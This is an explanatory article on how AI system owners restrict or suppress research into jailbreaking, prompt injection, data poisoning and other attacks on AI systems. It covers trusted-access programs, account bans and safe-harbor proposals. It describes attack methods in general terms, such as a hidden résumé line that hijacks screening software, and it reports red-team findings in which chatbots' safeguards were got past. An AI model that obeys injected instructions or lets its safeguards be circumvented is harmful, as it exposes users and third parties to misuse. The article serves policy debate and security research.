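# Suppression of research into disrupting AI systems

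## What AI disruption research is and how owners can restrict it

AI disruption research is the study of ways to make an AI system fail, misclassify, leak or stop. Researchers often do this work uninvited, which can quickly lead to disputes with whoever runs the system. In June 2025 the British security firm Pen Test Partners reported flaws in the customer chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, and got no reply. When the firm followed up on LinkedIn, a Eurostar security executive suggested that its persistence could look like blackmail, according to the firm's account in SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025).

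Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the first email. City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* adds that the company had changed or outsourced its reporting process and lost any record of the report. Eurostar also said that the chatbot never had access to sensitive customer data. A developer of the testing tool Promptfoo, who writes as mldangelo, argued that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities but normal language model behavior, chances to harden the system, and one minor web bug. He may well be right, but how serious a flaw is and how the owner should treat the person who reports it are separate matters, and overrating a finding does not make reporting it blackmail.

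"AI disruption research" describes work scattered over at least four communities and is not the name of an established field. The most academic community is adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, counted more than 2,000 papers since 2014. Red teamers test a system by attacking it as an adversary would, usually at the developer's request. Security researchers look for flaws in the model and in everything around it, such as the web page, the login and the server. Makers of privacy tools want an AI system to fail when it is used on them or on people they sympathize with.

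These groups disclose flaws differently. Security researchers customarily follow coordinated disclosure, telling the owner first and publishing after an agreed or reasonable time. A machine-learning academic may simply post a paper. The maker of a privacy tool has no reason to warn the owner, since a fix would break the tool. The groups have not always talked to each other much, and *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a July 2022 workshop, urged adversarial machine learning researchers and security practitioners to work together more closely. The differences in disclosure matter because most legal and corporate protection is for good-faith research, meaning testing done to find and fix flaws and designed to avoid harm. A privacy tool can be harmless and still fall outside that definition, because its maker does not want the flaw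 fixed.

### The main kinds of disruption

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines standard terms for these attacks, such as evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse. Six plainer headings cover most of the attacks.

The simplest attack is an altered input, where someone changes the images or text a system receives so that it gives a wrong answer. Musser and colleagues point out that such an attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary behavior, since a person who puts on sunglasses also makes face recognition harder.

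Data poisoning happens before the system is in use. Someone alters the data a model will learn from, and the model then behaves differently. A teacher could demonstrate it by labeling a few hundred tulips as roses before training a flower classifier. The stakes depend on the data. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, cite an experiment on a healthcare dataset in which poisoning changed the dosages of a tenth of the patients by 359%.

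Extraction means copying a model by sending it many queries and training a second model on the answers, or using its outputs to reconstruct some of the data behind it. A student could practice on a home-made classifier of dog breeds. Commercial models were not much safer, at least in 2020, when Siva Kumar and colleagues cited researchers who had recreated models hosted by Microsoft, IBM, Google and others with more than 80% accuracy for less than $3.

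A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has tried to prevent, such as a limerick from a chatbot that is supposed to discuss only train times. In prompt injection, a related technique, a model doing a job for its user follows an instruction in text from someone other than the user, such as a web page or an email. A job applicant could test for this by hiding a line in a résumé that tells the screening software to mention pineapples.

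Overloading a service means sending it more work than it can handle until it slows or stops. Engineers do this harmlessly to their own spare servers before a busy shopping day. Finally, physical interference acts on a camera, a microphone or the scene in front of it. Putting tape over a laptop's webcam is a mild example. In a more serious one, researchers used stickers to make Tesla's self-driving system veer off the highway. Such stickers are also altered inputs, so the categories overlap.

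Many of these flaws are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs, which affects every later argument about disclosure. A company can usually patch a bug, but Musser and colleagues explain that removing a flaw from a model may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal job, and may not succeed at all. What counts as a flaw is also often unclear. Piao, Li and Woods (2026), in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, examined AI vendors' policies for receiving and rewarding reports, and their categories put prompt injection and data poisoning alongside hallucination and harmful output, which need no attacker.

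### Whose interests a study touches

A system owner is the company or public body that develops, deploys or operates an AI system and can limit access to it. Many systems have several owners, and a single study can cause problems for all of them. The developer builds the system, the deployer uses it in a shop or an office, and a state operator, such as a police force, runs it with public authority.

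Flock Safety, an American company, leases automated license plate readers to police departments, homeowners' associations and businesses, including the retailers Walmart and Home Depot. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes how the musician and engineer Benn Jordan made patterns that people hardly notice on a plate but that cause plate-reading software to misread the plate or miss it. The article says the patterns confuse software such as YOLOv8 and OpenALPR, but does not report a test on Flock's own. If the method also works on Flock's software, Flock has a less reliable product, retailers have gaps in their parking-lot data, and the police lose a way of finding cars. Both the police and Flock can say that this makes the public less safe, though Flock also has sales to protect.

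Governments can also put pressure on outside researchers, even when the developer wants their scrutiny. In June 2026 Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic. A call from Amazon's chief executive reportedly helped alarm the Trump administration, which temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 and another model. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought in an outside security researcher to assess the finding, and that the administration then cast the researcher as a "radical Democrat". Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and said that the prompts were of a type meant to support defensive work.

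### What owners can do about it

An owner's means run from closing an account to keeping a state secret. They are listed here roughly in order of force.

Withdrawing access is the easiest way for owners to restrict this research. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same months, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. The figures do not separate researchers from fraudsters and spammers, and research presumably accounts for very little of the total. But a researcher whose account is banned appeals to the company that imposed the ban. Some owners also offer trusted access, a program that gives vetted people capabilities or permissions that others do not get. This helps the people admitted, but the owner decides who they are.

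Contract terms give owners grounds to ban researchers and sometimes to sue them. In December 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the social network X would expressly forbid "jailbreaking" from January 15, 2026. Even if no one enforces such a term, fear of the consequences can keep people from carrying out or publishing lawful research. Lawyers and researchers call this a chilling effect.

An owner needs little more than a press statement to accuse a researcher publicly. *Research Threats*, an archive kept by the disclosure project disclose.io, has many examples, nearly all about ordinary software. According to the archive, after someone published unpatched Windows flaws, Microsoft responded in May 2026 with a statement that mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with law enforcement. Security researchers took this as a threat against the person who published the flaws.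 Microsoft then clarified that it did not intend to pursue legal action solely for legitimate research.

Owners usually send a lawyer's letter before filing a civil suit, and the dispute often ends there. Flock sent one to Will Freeman, claiming that DeFlock, his website mapping the company's cameras, diluted its trademark. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represents Freeman, rejected the demand, as described in its *Anti-Surveillance Mapmaker Refuses Flock Safety's Cease and Desist Demand* (2025). This dispute was about scrutiny rather than disruption, because the map does not interfere with the cameras. Later that year, after an independent researcher had compiled security findings about its devices, Flock took the milder step of publishing a response (Flock Safety, 2025).

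Some owners sue researchers. Newag, a Polish train manufacturer, sued members of the research group Dragon Sector in 2024 for copyright infringement and unfair competition after they reported software locks that stopped trains serviced by competitors. Newag denies building such locks into its trains. In the United States, an owner may also sue under Section 1201, the part of copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has sued a user for breach of its terms. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI accuses the defendant of generating child sexual abuse material, which has nothing to do with research, but it also alleges that he engineered prompts to defeat the safeguards,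 which jailbreak researchers do too.

Owners can bring in the police by filing a criminal complaint. The usual basis is computer-misuse law, the criminal and civil law against accessing computers without authorization or damaging them. The main federal example in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), whose application to attacks on AI is contested. In Malta, four computer-science students told the company FreeHour about flaws in its timetable app, gave it 90 days to fix them and asked whether the report qualified for a reward. Police searched the homes of three of them. FreeHour said that lawyers had advised it to report the email because it mentioned payment and a "90 day ultimatum". A deadline and a question about a reward are standard in coordinated disclosure, but they can look like extortion to a company that has never received such a report. Something similar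 may have happened at Eurostar.

Lobbying for a law goes further, because a law binds people the owner has never heard of. Florida has a statute that shows what such a law could look like. Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025) makes it a misdemeanor to buy or possess a device that interferes with the recording of a license plate, a more serious misdemeanor to make or distribute one, and a felony to use one to commit a crime or escape arrest. It contains no exception for research and does not mention AI. Carscoops connected it to Jordan's work and suggested that a driver who used his decal could now go to jail. Flock lobbies, and The Decoder puts the combined spending of Flock and its main investor, Andreessen Horowitz, at more than $92 million, but this does not establish that Flock had any part in the Florida statute.

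Only governments can classify research. Classifying a finding can make it a crime for people with authorized access to pass it on, and outsiders may never learn that the research took place. A private owner can benefit from classification when it sells to the military or the intelligence services.

### Telling suppression from justified restriction

A restriction is any rule or act that limits research, whatever the reason for it. Suppression is a restriction that serves the owner's interest in avoiding scrutiny or disruption more than it prevents harm from the research. Owners seldom announce which of the two they have in mind, and many probably have mixed motives. So it helps to ask about things that an outsider can check:

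1. Does the rule target harm or findings?
2. Is there a workable lawful route to doing the research and publishing it?
3. Would the owner treat favorable findings the same way?
4. Can someone other than the owner review the decision?

Owners can prevent harm by banning researchers from reading other customers' conversations, but a ban on publishing test results restricts findings, even if owners defend it as a safety measure.

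A lawful route has to be workable as well as available. Eurostar had a published disclosure policy, and Pen Test Partners used it to no effect. The best route usually includes a safe harbor, a promise or legal rule that protects research from lawsuits, prosecution or account bans if it meets stated conditions. Legislators have been slow to write one. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, on disclose.io's blog, examines ten American state bills on advanced AI and finds that none includes a safe harbor for AI-assisted security research.

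It is hardest to establish whether the owner would treat favorable findings the same way, because nobody complains about a flattering test. The owner's marketing is a good place to look for evidence.

The mildest ways of restricting research can be the least accountable to outsiders. A lawsuit or prosecution frightens researchers far more than the closure of an account, but it puts the matter before a judge, whereas an account closure usually stays between the researcher and the company. Classification is both severe and hard to review.

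No single answer is decisive. Companies close spammers' accounts every day without outside review, and hardly anyone would call that suppression.

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells software that scores rental applications, and a chain of landlords and a city housing office use it. A graduate student opens an account on Larkfield's public demonstration site, submits made-up applications, and finds that trivially rewording the cover letter turns a rejection into an acceptance. She tells Larkfield and says she will publish in 90 days. Larkfield closes her account under a term that forbids publishing performance results without its consent. It offers her a place in its reward program if she agrees never to discuss the flaw. Meanwhile, its website quotes a professor who tested the software without consent and found it accurate.

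This is suppression on any reasonable reading. The term concerns publication, and no real applicant was at risk. Anyone who follows the lawful route can never publish, yet the professor broke the same rule and was given a place on the website. Larkfield is the only body that will hear an appeal.

The case would be different if the student had tested on the housing office's live queue and her invented applicants had moved ahead of real families. Larkfield would then be restricting her research with good reason if it suspended her account, gave her a separate copy to test on, left her free to publish and let an outside arbitrator hear her objection.

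In a harder case between these two, Larkfield lets her publish the existence of the flaw at once but asks her to withhold the exact wording until it has retrained the model, since any applicant could use that wording to jump the queue. The request is meant to prevent harm, and it is fair for some months. But the retraining may fail, as it can with flaws of this kind, and she would then never be free to publish the rest. A request that was reasonable in March could be suppression a year later, even if its terms stayed the same, and somebody other than Larkfield would have to decide when that had happened.

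## The case for letting owners decide who tests their systems

AI companies mostly think that whoever runs a system should decide who may attack it, by what methods, and when the results are published. They agree with their critics that outsiders should test AI systems, but not about who should choose those outsiders. Anthropic, for example, has run a bounty program for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests, but newcomers had to apply for an invitation.

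### Researchers and abusers look alike

A company that runs a chatbot can rarely tell from a message why someone wrote it. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code" in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). That request could come from a programmer who wants to patch the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. OpenAI conceded in the same announcement that restrictions meant to prevent harm had created friction for good-faith work.

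Jailbreak research is even harder to tell from abuse. To test whether a model will write ransomware, a researcher has to ask it for ransomware, and if the model complies, the researcher has the same output an abuser would. Owners also take abusers to court, as Microsoft and xAI have done, and would prefer not to have to establish first whether each person was doing research.

Some people do abuse AI systems. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams until OpenAI banned its accounts. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned Russian accounts that pushed pro-Russian narratives with AI-written posts and a fake "sovereignty" index. But a fraudster who wants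 a love letter seldom needs a jailbreak, and nobody would mistake the request for security research. Malicious hacking requests look much more like security research, and the stakes in hacking rose sharply in 2026.

The best evidence for this is *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed the security of its design, and did not deliberately add any vulnerabilities. Both OpenAI models broke in anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In April, the first model to finish one of the institute's earlier test networks did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

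Other testers have found a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, though neither model solved any in the top category. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result.

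Zero Energy had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a well-defended company should be harder to break into. The institute also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which helps the owners' case. Customers get the same model with the safeguards on, so the safeguards are most of what separates a customer from the abilities that the institute measured. Anyone who publishes a way around them gives readers those abilities. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still worked, and an abuser can make many attempts.

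The strength of this argument depends on how capable the model is. A jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra could help someone break into a hospital's network, but a jailbreak of Eurostar's chatbot could not. Companies that run weak systems therefore cannot rely on this argument.

### Slow repairs, other people's losses and the owner's liability

Owners can fairly say that researchers' disclosure habits, which come from ordinary software, suit AI models badly. A 90-day deadline makes sense if the company can ship a patch within 90 days. Musser and colleagues expected that when developers can't completely fix a flaw, they would be more likely to leave the system online and try to limit the damage. A researcher who then publishes on day 91 gives abusers a working method that users have no protection against.

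But a flaw that is never fixed would then stay secret forever, as Larkfield's might, and secrecy helps only if abusers do not find the flaw themselves. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, rates the guardrails on hosted models as modestly effective and considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, partly because they can switch to open models, which anyone can download and run. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. So guarding a closed model may give defenders around half a year, which is worth having if they use it but cannot justify keeping a flaw secret permanently.

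The people who get hurt are often third parties rather than the researcher or the owner. Rescorla gives the example of an AI assistant that leaks its user's messages when it summarizes a malicious email. Publishing a reliable method for writing such emails would harm users who had never heard of the research. Owners rightly argue that somebody has to protect these people from researchers' decisions, but this doesn't show that the owner should be the one to do it. An owner who keeps a system online despite a known flaw also puts users at risk without asking them, while earning money from them.

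An owner has a stronger claim to choose who tests its system when it has to answer for misuse. After Amazon found a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using the model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access two weeks later. Anthropic bore the consequences of what another company's testers had found, and if governments are going to punish owners for jailbreaks, owners can reasonably ask for some control over who looks for them. But the same episode gives every AI company a reason to hope that nobody finds the next jailbreak, which makes these companies a poor choice to appoint the testers.

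Finally, the system is the owner's property. Every query to a hosted model runs on computers that the owner pays for, so the owner may turn away people who probe it for weaknesses. This is a good reason to forbid an overload test on a live service, but not to forbid publication, because owning a system doesn't mean owning the facts about its weaknesses. The argument also doesn't cover research on an open model that the researcher runs at home.

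### What a filter does to researchers

Researchers and abusers look alike, so a filter that flags abusers will also flag researchers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company has 10 million users, including 5,000 abusers and 1,000 researchers. Its filter flags 90% of both groups and 0.01% of everyone else, and the company blocks every flagged account.

| Group | Accounts | Blocked without vetting | Blocked with vetting |
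| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusers | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,455 |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 900 | 180 |
| Everyone else | 9,994,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 6,400 | about 5,600 |

Without vetting, the company blocks about 6,400 accounts. Only 900 of them (14%) belong to researchers, but those 900 are 90% of all the researchers on the service, so the filter has nearly ended outside research there. A company defending its filter will probably quote the 14% figure.

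Loosening the filter would let through five more abusers for each additional researcher, because there are five abusers for every researcher and the filter treats them alike. Reducing the number of blocked researchers from 900 to 180 this way would let through another 3,600 abusers.

Vetting lets many more researchers work while letting through only a few more abusers. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 researchers prove who they are and the company exempts them from its filter, but 50 of 5,000 abusers also get exemptions. The filter still blocks 90% of everyone else, or 180 researchers and 4,455 abusers. Compared with no vetting, 720 more researchers can work and the company stops 45 fewer abusers. This is the best argument for trusted access, and it holds under a wide range of assumptions.

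Vetting could still go wrong. Approved users generally get a more permissive model, so the 50 abusers with approval might do more damage than the 500 who get past the filter without it. The 200 researchers left out, a fifth of the total, may also not be a random sample. If they are the people who work anonymously, live in a country the company excludes or have annoyed the company before, vetting excludes the tests the company was least likely to commission.

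### How trusted-access programs work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could request an invitation. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that people whom the company's automated checks had cut off from the model could also regain access through the program. OpenAI acknowledged there that joining would not suit everyone, and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

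By April, OpenAI was expanding its cyber defense program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. But in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

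The program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models, the Cyber Verification Program, has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults and organizations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, sorting and patching flaws |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations | Advanced authorized security tests, controlled research into new flaws |
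| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack tools |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, after a review with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids |

Applicants must give up some privacy. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and by default it retains the data of everyone in the program. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. A security researcher's essay, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's checks to the ones banks run on new customers and objects that offensive research can no longer come from an anonymous account. For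 the higher tiers, Anthropic also wants evidence of competence, such as professional certifications or public credit for finding a flaw. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand is currently slowing Red Team decisions.

OpenAI gives individual researchers less access than it gives organizations. It keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Daybreak Blue users, and individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red. An independent researcher therefore has no regular way to get fewer refusals from the model that beat Zero Energy.

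More fundamentally, both programs are mainly for people who use AI to test something else. Daybreak covers systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, which excludes OpenAI's own safeguards unless OpenAI agrees. Anthropic's program includes independent bug-bounty work and coordinated disclosure, so Pen Test Partners could perhaps have used Claude to examine Eurostar's chatbot under Eurostar's disclosure policy. But Defense Access does not appear to permit researchers to jailbreak Claude itself for a paper. They would need something like the invitation-only bounty. Trusted access is a good solution for security professionals obstructed by filters, but it does much less for people who study how to make the owner's own model fail.

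### Account bans and appeals

Under its terms for business customers, OpenAI may suspend an approved user's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. If someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms, the customer must also cover third parties' claims, without the usual limits on liability. A large security firm can probably accept these terms, but a university lawyer might not sign them.

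Users banned by OpenAI or Anthropic appeal to the company that banned them. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed Daybreak verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In a letter that the recipient posted online, Anthropic (2026) told a user of its program to report wrongful blocks through a form that its own team reviews.

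Few appeals against bans succeed, although the proportion has risen. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. In the first half of 2026, the rate was about 11%. Anthropic's reviewers may have become more lenient, or the company may have banned more people by mistake.

Individual complaints give some idea of what the mistakes look like, though usually only from the user's side. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs attributes being banned to having pasted in the résumés of people who test security by attacking it. OpenAI rejected the appeal in what the recruiter took to be a form letter, and refused to consider another. Another user, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), had approved access for more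 than a month, lost it through a technical fault, verified again as instructed, and then turned out to be ineligible. OpenAI has confirmed that it removed some users' access because of its own error, and has apologized, but it does not guarantee that they will get it back.

The complaint that drew the most attention came from a security researcher who posts as log4j. On October 23, 2026, they announced that OpenAI had deactivated their account, along with about $500 of credit, for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher said they had only been reverse engineering (working out how software operates from the finished product) a Samsung television that they owned. The fullest report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), is in Chinese. After 11 days OpenAI restored the account and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. Meanwhile, an OpenAI researcher known as roon had written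 that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the line is hard to draw, and that OpenAI's coding tool Codex had never banned reverse engineering. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (2026) also reports that OpenAI called the blocks accidental.

OpenAI was probably telling the truth. It had no secrets to protect in a Samsung television, and a mistaken ban that the system's owner reverses is not suppression. But log4j had a following, and the recruiter, whose story is at least as sympathetic, apparently did not. Two cases prove little, but an appeal system that works better for people with a following would serve graduate students badly. Some users will leave. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, expects that people hacking their own devices will turn to local and open-weight models, where no company can close their accounts.

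### The owner as judge of its own critics

The main objection to letting owners decide is that they end up judging their own critics. A company can refuse a hostile researcher, call the refusal a safety decision, and then decide the researcher's appeal.

Owners can reply that they judge identity and security, not opinions. In October, Anthropic listed factors it considers when it turns an organization down, including the kind of work the organization does, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, its legal environment, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Criticism of Anthropic is not on the list. But these factors are broad enough that an owner with worse motives could use them to justify almost any refusal. If the owner also declines to explain its checks, as OpenAI does with failed verifications, the researcher has no way to find out whether the stated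 reason was the real one.

They can also reply that they need researchers, since turning good ones away makes a company's product worse. This is plausible for a developer whose models attract thousands of attackers, because the attackers will find whatever the researchers would have found. It is less plausible for a company like Larkfield. A landlord who buys its software may never learn that the scores are easy to manipulate, so Larkfield loses little by turning the student away.

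A practical reply, that abusers also appeal and lie, is harder to dismiss. In the invented example, the company has blocked 180 researchers and 4,455 abusers even after vetting, and any of those abusers can claim to be a researcher. An outside reviewer would have to pick out the researchers from about 25 times as many abusers, using evidence about how the filter works that abusers would want to see. No outside body could have handled the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in six months.

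That is a good reason for the owner to make the first decision, and to make it quickly, but a weak reason for the owner to make the final one. An outside reviewer could limit appeals to people with some evidence of their credentials, such as published work, a university post or a flaw they had already reported to the owner. It could also examine the owner's evidence in confidence, as arbitrators do in commercial disputes. The owner could still close an account within minutes, but it would have to justify keeping the account closed if the reviewer accepted a critic's appeal.

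## The case for testing without the owner's permission

Many independent evaluators and security researchers think an appeal to an outside reviewer comes too late. They want researchers who follow published rules to be free to test any AI system already in public use, even if its owner would not have picked them. The owner could still enforce the rules, but it could not turn a researcher away for being a nuisance or close an account because it disliked the results. The current debate goes back to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a proposal by 23 researchers, many of whom had tested AI models.

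### Why outsiders want to choose their own tests

A company that confirms a flaw in its own product has to pay for a repair and may have to explain itself to customers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) adds that developers like to boast about how well their models withstand outside attack, so accepting that someone has found a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. A written record of a known danger could also help a plaintiff prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. xAI may have feared liability, or nobody may have read the email, and a researcher can't tell which.

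The commercial argument is most convincing when a flaw hurts people who are not customers. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. In its terms, the company also threatened to recover money from users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property. That threat could also apply to people testing the model, because showing that it copies requires getting it to make copies. Midjourney's subscribers lose little when an image resembles an artist's work, so the company had little reason to run the test itself.

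Longpre and colleagues also doubt that in-house teams are large or varied enough to anticipate how people around the world will use a model. One of their co-authors had helped show that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in languages with little training data. More recently, research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The developers could have run the same tests. If they did and released the models anyway, the public still needed outsiders to reveal the weaknesses.

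Research that needs permission may never happen, or may happen in a milder form. According to Longpre and colleagues, some applicants to companies' access programs never heard back, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Others had an incentive to pick safer topics, such as text instead of images. Academics do publish many jailbreak papers, but Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to Congress, that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies. They give no figures.

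Developers invite some outsiders to test their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), but there are doubts about how independent the evaluators are. An evaluator who needs a company's goodwill to get access to its next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

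In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok covertly, so the companies could not prepare. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that all four at first refused to help with violence or damage to infrastructure. The investigators kept trying, and in under 12 hours on each platform they obtained information that the office judged viable for planning an attack.

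Outside researchers are biased too, because dramatic findings help them get publications, attention and sometimes bounties. But an owner can rebut an exaggerated paper in public, as Eurostar's defenders did. Public rebuttal is impossible when the owner never runs a test or never publishes the results.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues began by comparing the policies of seven developers as they stood in early 2024.

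| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Gives reasons for enforcement | Has an appeals process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Security research and, after OpenAI read a draft of the paper, some model safety research | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Google | None | Partly | No |
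| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No legal promise, but permits stress tests if users report harmful results | No | No |

Where protection existed, it mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. A researcher who got a model to write hate speech to show that it would was usually breaking the terms of service. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made their promises of protection much less reassuring.

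The authors knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. They acknowledged that their evidence was limited because it came from their own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. Readers could check the policies themselves but had to take most of the suspensions on trust.

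The proposal combines a legal safe harbor with a technical one. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue. The company agrees not to bring claims under Section 1201, to treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, and to waive any contract term that would forbid it. The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers who follow the rules, to restore accounts closed by mistake, and not to limit research because it might hurt the company's interests. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue can still block their access.

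The technical safe harbor is harder to run, since someone has to decide which accounts the company should leave alone. Longpre and colleagues would prefer to give that job to universities, government or non-profits. Each institution would get its own access keys, approve its own researchers, and answer for any misuse. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, could run a pilot. The University of Michigan had set a precedent in social media by acting as the intermediary for independent research on Meta's user data.

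For companies unwilling to give up that much control, the paper outlined an alternative. Researchers would register their plans in advance, listing a timetable and the topics that would break the usage policy. If the company's filter flagged an unregistered account, the company could suspend it. If the account was registered, the company would check that the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, that the violations matched the plan, and that nothing suggested a breach of the disclosure rules. If it still had concerns, it could suspend the account and contact the institution. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

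This is fairly close to trusted access. The researcher still needs somebody's approval, but a university can give it, and the owner has to justify a refusal to someone else. Only the legal half of the proposal allows testing without permission.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor. They pointed out that company promises, disclosure norms and Justice Department policy already protected security research on ordinary software, while safety research on AI had "few such protections". Three months later, Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to legislate. Several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government required it.

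### How coordinated disclosure fits AI flaws

The proposal borrows coordinated disclosure from software security, where the usual 90-day deadline gives a company a reason to act quickly. When a flaw affects several companies, a neutral body can settle the timing with all of them, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. Coordinated disclosure works best when the researcher can identify everyone affected, the companies can ship a patch, and everyone agrees that there is something to patch, but AI flaws often meet none of these conditions.

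A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. If a researcher tells only one company, its competitors stay exposed, but telling a dozen makes a leak more likely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the nondisclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs do not clearly allow researchers to warn other developers.

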